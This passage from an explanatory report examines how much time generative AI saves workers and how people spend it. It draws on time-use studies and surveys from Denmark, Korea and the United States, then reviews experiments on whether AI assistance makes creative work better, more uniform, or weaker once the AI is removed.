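The sales agents who worked with a voice bot got harder calls rather than shorter days. But over a much longer period, workers in industrial countries have gained a great deal of free time, and diaries and surveys show what they did with it. We can use these records and the first studies of AI at work to put real numbers into the formula for creative hours.

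### Working hours since 1870

The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimated how long people worked in 1870. The table compares their figures with 2017 estimates from the Penn World Table, an economic database.

| Country | Hours per worker, 1870 | Hours per worker, 2017 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,755 | 1,670 | 39% |
| United States | 3,096 | 1,757 | 43% |
| Germany | 3,284 | 1,354 | 59% |

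The comparison exaggerates the fall somewhat, because the early figures describe full-time production workers and the later ones include part-timers.

These figures give a rough long-run value for *k*, the share of saved time that people keep. Output per hour in Britain has grown more than tenfold since 1870, so a worker could now earn an 1870 income in about 275 hours a year, nearly 2,500 fewer than in 1870. British workers have taken about 1,100 of those saved hours as free time and the rest as higher income, so *k* is a little over 0.4.

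Workers gained this free time slowly, through laws, union bargaining and rising pay. The eight-hour day spread after the First World War, and Britain passed a law on paid holidays in 1938. Better machines do not always shorten the working year. Since about 1980, American output per hour has roughly doubled, while yearly hours per worker have hardly fallen.

### Keynes's forecast

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would have a standard of living four to eight times as high and might work only fifteen hours a week. Income per head in Britain has since grown more than fourfold, but full-time employees there still work more than 35 hours a week. Keynes himself noted one possible reason, which is that the wish to be better off than other people may have no limit, unlike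 some other needs.

Keynes was also less cheerful than Walker about what people would do with their leisure. He thought that people trained to strive would find it hard to enjoy themselves. He called the outlook "very depressing", judging by how the rich of his day spent their time.

### What people did with their free time

The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2007) compared American time diaries, in which people record everything they did in a day, from 1965 to 2003. Leisure rose by six to nine hours a week for men, mainly because they did less paid work, and by four to eight hours for women, mainly because they did less housework. Washing machines and dishwashers had presumably taken over some of the chores that Maciejewska wanted to be rid of, but people spent most of their extra leisure watching television.

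In 2019, Americans aged 15 and over averaged about 5.2 hours of leisure a day, according to the American Time Use Survey. They watched television for 2.8 of those hours. Reading took about a quarter of an hour, and sport and exercise slightly longer. The published summary groups making art or music with attending events and leisure travel in a category of other leisure, which totals about 22 minutes.

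Many people make things, but they don't spend long on it. In the National Endowment for the Arts' 2022 survey, about half of American adults said they had created or performed art in the past year, on a broad definition that includes crafts, singing and dancing. Earlier rounds covered particular arts. Between 1992 and 2008, the share of adults who painted or drew fell from about 10% to 9%, and the share who did creative writing stayed at about 7%. Sewing, weaving and similar crafts fell from 25% to 13%, while photography and film-making rose from 12% to 15% as digital cameras spread. These figures include anyone who did the activity even once, so they don't measure how much time people spent on it.

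Averages may be a poor guide to what people do with an extra hour, but recessions offer one test because they cut working time suddenly. Aguiar, Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis (2013) found that Americans spent about half of the working hours they lost around the 2008 recession on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30% on housework and other work at home. Many of these people had also lost income, which may have made it harder to enjoy the time or pay for art supplies. But when Japan and South Korea shortened the standard working week by law, people also spent the time they gained on leisure and personal care. So machines and laws can give people free time, but people have not spent most of it on creative activity.

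### How much time AI saves

So far AI has saved the average worker less than an hour a week. According to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, generative AI saved 2.2% of working hours in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in late 2024. In a forty-hour week, 2.2% is 53 minutes. Workers estimated their own savings in a national survey. In the same quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the past week. If they accounted for all the time saved, they each saved an average of about two and a quarter hours a week.

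The savings are also very unequal. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers that summer for *AI and Time at Work*. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and the 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of the total. Scientists save far more than most workers, at nearly seven hours on average. In households earning $100,000 or more, 54% of workers reported saving at least an hour, compared with 19% in households earning under $50,000. The respondents came from online panels rather than a random sample, but the gap is large. Wilde thought that exhausting, badly paid work kept people from art, and people in such jobs seem to be saving the least time with AI.

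People who save time by using AI may not have more energy left for creative work. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), published by the polling company Gallup, reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in mental effort. A clerk who gets home half an hour early but just as tired as before may be no more likely to draw.

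### More work in Denmark, more breaks in Korea

The largest study of what workers do with the time they save is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). It linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in eleven occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including journalism, teaching and software development. Among chatbot users, 85% said they put the time saved into other job tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. These are shares of users, not of hours, and users could evidently give more than one answer.

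Official records also indicate that chatbot users did not work noticeably shorter hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in hours among people who did and did not use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), estimated that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working time. If they had taken all of that time off, the drop in hours would have shown up in the records. The earlier version also estimated that only 3–7% of the productivity gain reached users' pay.

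What they did instead is less clear. In Tangermann's *You’ll Spit Take When You Hear How Little Time Workers Are Saving*, Humlum asks whether the next task a worker turns to is productive. Some of the work did not exist before AI. About 8% to 18% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, depending on what their employers had done to promote chatbots. Of the new tasks that involved AI, about 42% were generating ideas, drafts or insights from data, and 35% were checking AI's output or policing its use. The first group may include some creative work, which the formula would not count. The second includes teachers' attempts to detect homework written by AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had given them extra work, so for these teachers *s*, the time saved, was negative.

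By contrast, the Korean study *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) concludes that workers took the time AI saved them mainly as leisure on the job. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time each task took and how much of it people now got done, rather than asking for one overall estimate. Those who had used AI in the past week cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or 1.4% when spread over all workers, although about half of users saved almost nothing. The correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, practically zero.

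Their own figures support a weaker version of this. The share of users' time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. If people are active for most of their time at work, that is somewhat over a third of the 3.8% they saved. The rest may have gone to other tasks or to output that people did not report. Still, a third is much more than the Danish answers suggest. People who saved time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output had not changed.

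People are also limited in what they can do with free time at work. A novelist with a desk job might draft a paragraph between emails, but a potter cannot throw a bowl in the office. Even people who leave the building may not have long. In research by the video-meeting company Zoom, workers said they won back about 30 minutes a day and used it for errands and exercise (Royle, 2026, *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*).

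### Longer days in the United States

AI seems to have lengthened the working day at one American technology company with about 200 employees. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the company for eight months in 2025. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview that she regularly watched people work, sat in on meetings and carried out more than 40 interviews. Employees took on tasks that used to be someone else's job or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several pieces of work going at once while AI ran in the background.

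Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describe tiredness and unsustainable hours alongside a surge in productivity. The company they studied offered AI subscriptions to all staff but did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*. Ye says that people enjoyed the momentum while working with AI, but in hindsight felt busier and less able to switch off. The study covered one company in an industry unusually keen on AI and had no comparison group. AI may increase creative activity at work while reducing it at home. An employee might attempt a design that had seemed too difficult, but have less time for the piano because she is still prompting AI in the evening.

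Employers often raise their expectations too. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of workers in places where almost everyone used AI said their employer now expected more of them, compared with 25% where only a few people did. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* describes a smaller poll commissioned by the software company Hubstaff. In that poll, 46% of AI users said they had to handle more, and 26% put saved time into extra work.

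In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the American Time Use Survey to look for longer working hours across the United States. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could help with, and compared 2022 with 2023. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. From 2004 to 2023, exposure to AI of all kinds was associated with about 2.25 more hours of work. The lost leisure was mostly time away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling, while screen time hardly changed.

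The 2023 estimate is too large to be the effect of AI use alone. Suppose that 30% more people used AI in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. If AI lengthened only its users' weeks, each user would have had to work 12.5 extra hours a week to produce the difference, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Some of the difference probably reflects other changes that affected office and manual jobs differently in 2023. The longer record is steadier, but most of it predates generative AI and covers older technology, including software that monitors employees. Jiang and colleagues found that when remote work spread in 2020, hours also rose more among people whose jobs exposed them to such monitoring.

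### Time saved at home

At home, people keep the time that AI saves them. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used records of all online activity on the home computers of a large panel of American households from 2021 to 2024. They sorted websites into leisure, such as games, social media and video, and productive activities, such as education, job searches and shopping. Households that adopted ChatGPT used it mostly around productive tasks. They spent no more time on those tasks but much more on leisure browsing, whose share of their time online rose by about 30 percentage points.

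To separate the effect of ChatGPT from differences between households that adopt it and those that don't, the researchers used browsing habits from 2021. Households that spent more time that year on sites whose content ChatGPT could replace were later more likely to adopt it. A household with 2.7 times the exposure of an otherwise similar one was 1.9 percentage points more likely to use ChatGPT, and its leisure browsing grew by about 2.9% more. The researchers attributed that whole increase to the few extra adopters, which implies that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about four and a half.

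That is hard to believe as a typical effect. If people's browsing habits in 2021 led to even slightly more leisure browsing for some other reason, the division would magnify the error about fifty times. The direction of the result is more plausible than its size, and it fits the older diaries, in which people spent most of their free time on screens.

But the browsing records could easily miss creative work. They do not cover phones or anything people do offline, so an evening spent painting watercolours would not appear. The classification also applies to whole websites, according to Schubert's *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, so an hour spent learning guitar chords on a video site could count as leisure, like an hour of watching film trailers.

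### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who sets the hours. A household that finishes its online shopping early keeps all the time it saves. An employee with fixed hours and a fixed amount to produce can slow down or take a break, which is how Suh and Oh explain their Korean results. At the technology company there was always another project to start, so faster work led to more work. Jiang and colleagues found that hours rose most where workers had little bargaining power, which supports Mill's view that a machine shortens labour only under the right institutions. Seniority may also matter. Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reports that most ordinary workers do not say AI has shortened theirs, perhaps because bosses can more easily leave when they have finished.

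The studies also measure different things. Someone who says AI saved them three hours is comparing their week with an imagined one in which they did the same work without it, while a diary adds up the hours they actually worked. Both can be right, because a lawyer who drafts each contract in half the time but takes on three times as many saves time on each one and still works longer overall. People may also be reluctant to tell a survey that they spend saved time on breaks, which would make the Danish figure too low. Suh and Oh partly avoided this by asking separately about total hours and hours of actual work.

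Finally, Jiang and colleagues know people's jobs but not whether they use AI, so their results could include people whose hours changed because customers or competitors had adopted it. Studies of actual users avoid this problem, but busy people may be more likely to turn to AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, reports that heavy users spend up to 90 minutes more at work each day. Without knowing how long they worked before, nobody can tell whether AI caused the extra time.

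The Danish and Korean surveys are more useful for estimating *k* than the studies of total hours, because they ask about the saved time itself. They suggest that *k* is between 0.1 and 0.4 in the short run. The long-run British figure is at the top of that range, but British workers had well over a century to bargain.

### The formula with real numbers

The table applies the formula to a forty-hour week, leaving out *d*, the creative time a person gives up or hands to AI. The value of *s* for the average worker comes directly from the St. Louis series, and the value for the average user assumes that only people who used AI in the past week saved time. For *k*, the table uses 0.35 from the Korean survey and 0.1 as a rough reading of the Danish survey, which counted people rather than hours. For *c*, the share of kept time that people spend creating, it uses 0.07. That is the share of American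 leisure in the "other" category, which includes art and music among other activities, so the true average must be lower.

| Case | Minutes saved per week (*s*) | *k* | *c* | Creative minutes gained per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker, Danish *k* | 53 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Average AI user, Korean *k* | 135 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 3.3 |
| Worker who saves eight hours, Korean *k* | 480 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 12 |
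| Average AI user who keeps everything and creates for half of it | 135 | 1 | 0.5 | 67 |

In the first three cases, someone who hands AI 15 minutes of creative work a week ends up with less creative time than before. Only the last person gains a useful amount, and that gain depends on an invented value of *c* and on the person keeping all the time saved. Larger savings would yield proportionally more creative time. If AI saved the average worker a whole day a week, the first case would yield a little over three minutes of creative time.

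*c* is the least certain number in the first three terms. Researchers have measured *s* repeatedly, if roughly, and have at least asked about *k*. But the Danish survey grouped all breaks and leisure together, and the browsing study could not detect time spent drawing in a sketchbook. The American diaries record arts and crafts, but Jiang and colleagues grouped hobbies with reading and sport. Average leisure is a poor substitute, because people may not spend an extra free hour as they spent earlier ones, and they differ enormously. Someone with a half-finished novel might spend every spare hour on it, and Irish artists who received a basic income spent more time on their art. For someone with no such project, *c* may be zero.

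To measure *c* properly, researchers would have to give AI to a randomly chosen group and have everyone in the study keep time diaries for several months, with a separate category for making things. A cheaper start would be to ask American Time Use Survey respondents whether they use AI and how much time it saves them.

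## How does working with generative AI change what people create and what they can create alone?

The formula for creative hours treats an hour of writing with a chatbot the same as an hour of writing alone, if both count as creating. But the resulting stories may differ, and so may what each writer can do without help a week later. In most experiments, generative AI made each person's work somewhat better and different people's work more alike. Fewer experiments have tested what people can create alone afterwards. These found losses after some kinds of help but not others, and most of the experiments lasted less than an hour.

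### Better stories

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

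Stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness meant that a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. Access to a single idea brought smaller gains, of 5.4% for novelty and 3.7% for usefulness. Readers enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more but did not find them funnier. Writers rated their own stories about the same with or without AI.

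This experiment reversed the division of labour that Coons proposed, since GPT-4 supplied ideas and people wrote the sentences.

Later reviews also found that AI improves individual work, though their estimates of the gain differ. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI outscored people without it by 0.27 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 61% of those without. Another meta-analysis, *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, found an effect twice as large, 0.54, across 44 studies, which would put the average AI user ahead of about 71% of those without it. It also found signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more readily than null ones, so the true gain may be smaller.

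Holzner and colleagues also found that AI alone was about as creative as people alone. Most of the models they covered, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. Current models would probably raise people's creativity scores more, but a higher score could also mean that less of the work is the person's own.

Most of these studies compare people who have AI with people who have no help, but people without AI can also work with someone else. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each had GPT-4o as a partner. The pairs thought of unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories, taking turns to go first. The pairs with AI looked more creative, but mainly because GPT-4o wrote more. People's own contributions were less creative with an AI partner than with a human one, and human pairs worked together better over time.

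A newer model might be a better partner than GPT-4o. But even if AI helps people do better work than they would alone, it can make their work worse when it replaces a bandmate or co-author.

### More pictures

Zhou and Lee (2024) studied what happened when artists began using image generators, with data on more than four million works by over 50,000 people on an online art platform. After adopting the generators, artists produced 25% more works, and each viewer of a picture was 50% more likely to mark it as a favourite. The artists' most unusual subjects became more unusual, but their subjects became less novel on average. Their pictures also became less novel visually.

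These artists chose to use AI, and some might have produced more without it. The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing them with artists who did not adopt AI.

A follow-up study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), looked more closely at new subjects in the work of 31,076 digital artists between August 2021 and December 2023. The researchers described the subject of each picture in words and placed it on a map, with similar subjects close together. They then drew a boundary around the outermost pictures and counted those at its corners as new ideas. After the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, artists who used AI gradually came to produce more of these new ideas than similar artists who didn't.

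Artists using AI produced more new ideas by making more pictures. Each picture was less likely to contain a new idea, and the researchers found that combining human and AI had no benefit beyond allowing more attempts. In an invented example, an artist who used to make ten pictures a month, one of them new, now makes forty, two of them new. She has twice as many new ideas, but the share of her pictures that contain one has fallen from 10% to 5%. Whether this counts as more creative depends on whether anyone has time to look through all forty pictures to find the two new ones.

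The new ideas also came from more people. Before image generators appeared, the top tenth of the artists who later adopted them produced nearly 35% of that group's new ideas. By late 2023, the top tenth's share had fallen to about 23%. Among artists who did not adopt AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30%.

### Who gains most

Before the story experiment, each writer took a quick creativity test, listing ten words as different in meaning as possible. Those who scored low gained most from AI. When they could get up to five ideas from it, their stories scored 10.7% higher for novelty and 11.5% higher for usefulness, and readers found them up to 26.6% better written. This brought them level with the high scorers, whose stories were already good and did not improve with AI. *Uneven Gains* also found larger benefits for non-experts than for experts.

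Like the customer-support assistant, and unlike the sales bot, GPT-4 helped the weaker performers most, probably because it did the part they found hard. But a better story written with GPT-4's help does not show that a weak writer has become better at writing, and the weaker writers may have learned less than the others.

### How researchers measure sameness

An editor who reads only one story cannot tell whether AI has made stories more alike, because sameness is a property of a set. To measure it, researchers use software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then usually calculate the cosine similarity of each pair:

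**similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)**

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two texts with identical lists score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. The average score over all pairs measures how alike the texts in the whole set are.

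In an invented example, Ana writes a ghost story, Ben writes about a ghost at a football match, and Chloe writes about the sea. Each story is described by a list showing whether it contains a ghost, football, the sea and an old letter, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ana's list is (1, 0, 0, 0), Ben's is (1, 1, 0, 0) and Chloe's is (0, 0, 1, 0). All three then ask the same chatbot for help, and it suggests to each of them that the hero finds an old letter. Readers like the letter and rate every story one point higher.

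| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating out of 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben's rating | 6 | 7 |
| Chloe's rating | 4 | 5 |
| Similarity of Ana's and Ben's stories | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Similarity of Ana's and Chloe's | 0 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of Ben's and Chloe's | 0 | 0.41 |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.24 | 0.57 |

Every story has improved, but the stories are on average more than twice as similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but readers as a group have less variety to choose from.

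If Ana alone had used the letter, the average similarity would have fallen to 0.17, because her story would have had less in common with Ben's. A suggestion can therefore make a set of stories more varied if one person uses it but less varied if everyone does.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can say what most of them stand for. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, point out that researchers can also choose from a vast number of embedding models, and that the choice can affect the result. Some studies avoid the problem by asking people to judge how varied the ideas are.

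### Does AI make people's work more alike?

Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the others written under the same conditions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were 11% and 9% of that range. The stories had moved towards the ideas GPT-4 suggested.

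The best overall estimate of how much AI makes creative work more alike comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but clear effect. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations, so a typical piece made with AI resembled the other pieces more than about 63% of unaided work did. Holzner and colleagues had earlier reported a much larger loss of variety, 0.86, but only a minority of their 28 studies measured variety.

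The effect was strongest when people looked for solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker when they listed unusual uses for a paperclip, a test of divergent thinking (producing many different ideas from one starting point). Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, suggests that people with a specific problem to solve rely more on AI's predictable answers. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small loss of variety outside the laboratory, in studies comparing essays and artworks published before and after AI tools spread. But they had few such studies, and too little evidence on music to say whether songs are becoming more alike.

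MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* reports that in other tasks, including humorous captions and stories that people wrote together, Doshi, Hauser and several colleagues also found better individual work but less variety.

Using different chatbots may not add much variety. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same verbal creativity tests. Individual chatbots did at least as well as the average person on most of the tests, but their answers were much more alike than people's. When the researchers adjusted the settings to make the chatbots more random, the chatbots produced nonsense. Companies train their models on much of the same text, which probably explains some of the similarity. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) notes that earlier studies each tested particular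 models at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the similarity is fading as models improve.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. Because this compares human essays with a model's, it doesn't show whether people who use a model write less varied essays than people who work alone. Someone who edits a model's draft may restore much of the missing variety.

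In two experiments by Jo and Raghavan, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. Of those with access, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked for at least one complete draft. The AI's drafts were very similar to each other, and the stories often shared features such as opening with "I woke up". People rarely submitted the drafts unchanged, and their editing restored much of the variety, but on most measures texts written without the AI were still more varied.

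The researchers also offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among AI users, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches. The stories showed the same tendency, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants rewarded for originality still used AI but copied less of its text, and their writing was slightly lower in technical quality. In the story experiment, they spent up to 50% longer on their prompts, but their stories did not become correspondingly more varied. Most of the variety they regained seems to have come from their own edits.

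This suggests that experiments with paid volunteers may exaggerate the loss, because a volunteer with no reason to stand out can accept the first decent draft, which a novelist competing for readers has good reason to reject. But much of what people write, from greetings cards to product descriptions, is closer to the volunteer's task than the novelist's.

### When AI ideas add variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect in an experiment with 844 volunteers from more than 40 countries. Each volunteer saw example ideas for using a common object, such as a tyre, ranked them by creativity and then added an idea. The examples came either from earlier participants alone or from them and ChatGPT. New ideas then became examples for the next people, in chains of twenty.

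Ideas grew more alike along the chain when all the examples came from people, as each person picked up what others had written. This did not happen when many of the examples came from ChatGPT, and the ideas people submitted were more varied overall, though no more creative on average. A smaller number of AI examples had little effect.

These volunteers saw a chatbot's ideas mixed with other people's, as someone scrolling through a website might, but they didn't work with the chatbot and nobody told them to use any of the ideas. They were copying one another, and AI brought in suggestions from outside the group, just as Ana's letter made her story less like Ben's. In the experiments that found more sameness, people started from separate ideas and AI drew them towards a shared source.

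A writers' group that keeps reusing the same plots might gain variety from a few AI suggestions. But if every group starts by asking the same model for a plot, their plots are likely to become more alike.

### What people can create once the AI is gone

All these results describe work that people made with AI or after seeing its ideas. To test what happens to people's own ability, researchers have to take the AI away. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) did this in two experiments with 1,100 people.

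In the first experiment, 460 people spent two minutes on each of three objects, thinking of unusual uses for it. Some had no help, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and some saw seven strategies for coming up with their own. They then played the computer game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without help. The second experiment tested convergent thinking, which means narrowing possibilities down to one good answer. Its 640 participants looked for a word that goes with three others, as "book" goes with shelf, log and worm. GPT-4o gave some people its answer and others related words as guidance.

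The table compares people who had received each kind of help with people who never had any, based on how they did in the final, unaided round.

| Unaided result | After AI gave ideas or answers | After AI gave strategies or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Originality of ideas | No clear difference | Lower |
| Number of ideas | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Variety of each person's ideas | No clear difference | Lower |
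| Word problems solved | No clear difference | Lower by 10.6 percentage points |

Kumar and colleagues warn that AI may hinder people's independent creativity, but in their results only the coaching did clear harm. That is surprising, since coaching that makes people think sounds better for them than being given answers. The coaching may have been poor. It was a fixed text rather than a conversation, and it was longer than the answers and took more effort to read, so people may have been tired by the last round.

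Participants made little use of the AI's ideas and so had little chance to become dependent on the AI, which makes the lack of harm from those ideas less reassuring. The AI's ideas scored nearly half a point higher for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ones participants submitted, so anyone who had copied them all would have done better.

In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students did two creative tasks a day for a week, thinking of uses for everyday objects and suggesting new features for products. Half of them used ChatGPT on days two to six. By day six, their lists of uses scored 39.8 for novelty, compared with 14.8 for students working alone. On day seven everyone worked alone, and the former ChatGPT users lost nearly all of their lead. The researchers concluded that the two groups were equally creative that day, and reached the same conclusion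 when they tested the students again a month later, still without AI.

The former ChatGPT users lost the benefit of the tool, but that doesn't mean they lost any creative ability. They did no worse than students who had worked alone all week, and two of the detailed comparisons slightly favoured them. The scores therefore give little support to Liu and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT "boxes" people's creative ability in the long run.

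Their evidence on how similar people's ideas become is more worrying. On the first day, ideas were about equally similar within each group. A month later, when everyone suggested uses for a sponge without AI, average similarity was 0.39 among those who had used ChatGPT and 0.33 among the others. Kumar and colleagues also found that people who had seen AI's strategies kept producing more similar ideas as a group after the help stopped, but people who had seen its ideas did not. De Rooij and Biskjaer found some sign of a lasting effect when they pooled the few studies that had looked for one.

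People may remember the kinds of answers ChatGPT gave and return to them. But the month-long result comes from 61 students and a single object, a sponge, so it needs to be replicated.

### Puzzles, colonoscopies and maps

Experiments on reasoning have found clearer losses than experiments on creativity have. According to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes did much worse once they lost access to it. They also gave up more readily, especially if they had used it to get direct answers. The loss of persistence may matter more for creative work than the loss of accuracy, because a first draft is usually bad and the writer has to keep going.

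Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI. When asking for help cost less, people asked more often. Those who asked did worse on later puzzles without AI, and people who put in more effort of their own improved more. Weaker puzzlers may have been more likely to ask, so the lower scores cannot be attributed entirely to AI. The study also found that people's results with AI overstated their later ability.

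Nearly all of this evidence comes from single-session experiments. Kumar and colleagues' experiments took 10 to 12 minutes, and Jo and Raghavan's took about 25 and 12 minutes. The longest of these creativity experiments, by Liu and colleagues, lasted a month but included only five days of AI use. By contrast, a young illustrator might use an image generator every working day for years.

Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, argue that using generative AI could gradually weaken people's ability to have ideas. They suggest that people would get less practice, become less patient with uncertainty, lose confidence and get worse at judging which ideas are good. They present no data on this, but propose testing it by following people for two to four years and measuring what they can do with and without AI.

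Until someone does that, the nearest evidence comes from other skills. One study reviewed in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors performed before their clinics adopted AI with 648 that they performed without AI afterwards. Doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The patients may have differed, and spotting a growth is recognition rather than invention, but the doctors were experienced and had been exposed to AI for only months.

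Gupta and Shabista's closest comparison is with satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that people who relied on it more over three years had steeper declines in spatial memory. But they retested only 13 people, and creativity is a much broader ability than finding one's way. A writer who lets AI supply plots may get worse at plotting but still describe faces as well as before.

### Thinking first and asking later

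Several studies suggest that people should come up with their own ideas before they see the AI's. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2025), writers who thought alone before getting AI help produced more original ideas and felt more confident in their creative ability than writers who had help from the start.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) gives a plausible reason. The researchers interviewed 19 people while they watched replays of themselves writing with an AI assistant that suggested text. The writers had moved from searching their memories for something to say to judging and extending what the AI proposed. A writer who has no idea of their own to compare with the AI's can only accept or reject it.

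In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) built this principle into a chatbot that wrote text for people only after their essay contained a position and a supporting argument. In an experiment with 398 people, those who used it spent longer writing and sent more prompts than people with an ordinary chatbot, but they spent less time later checking AI-written passages, so the total time was about the same. Most of the researchers worked at Google. The essays were about the four-day week, and these results concern effort and checking rather than originality.

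Whether the person or the AI goes first is only part of the answer. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* reports a randomised trial in which 112 students wrote stories alone, with AI going first, with AI following, or with both working in parallel. As the title says, working in sequence made the stories less creative, which presumably includes those where the AI followed. Zhi and colleagues (2026) found that early access to AI helped people think critically when they were short of time but could impair their thinking when they had enough.

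How similar people's work becomes also depends on what they ask the AI to do. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan on writing advertisements. The similarity of people's advertisements rose by 60% when AI wrote the copy and by 32% when it only reviewed what they had written. The paper's own remedy is to give the AI different personas, which in the earlier example would mean offering Ana a letter, Ben a missing dog and Chloe a storm.

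Sources agree less about asking AI how to approach a problem. Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* (2026) recommends it based on a classroom experiment by Brian Uzzi, but Kumar and colleagues found that similar help, in the form of strategy lists, left participants less original. A conversation about one's own problem may work better than a ready-made list, though neither study compared the two.

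People do not seem to develop better habits simply by using AI more. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, participants with more AI experience relied more on its suggestions, and their writing was more alike.

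## Have human creators published less since generative AI arrived?

Participants in the experiments on creating with AI had to make something, but outside the laboratory people can respond to AI by publishing less or stopping altogether. Economists have looked for this response in the records of websites where people post art, share photographs or sell books. On most of the image sites they studied, people who had posted before an AI tool or policy arrived posted 10% to 50% less afterward, but e-book authors did not publish less. Newcomers using AI also added many works, often far more than the number lost from established creators.

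Posts can fall for more than one reason. One is crowding out, in which people make less work because of competition from machine-made work, as when an illustrator loses her audience to AI pictures and gives up. Artists may also withhold work from a site in protest because it has let an AI company train on their work. They may still draw as much as before and show the pictures somewhere else.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

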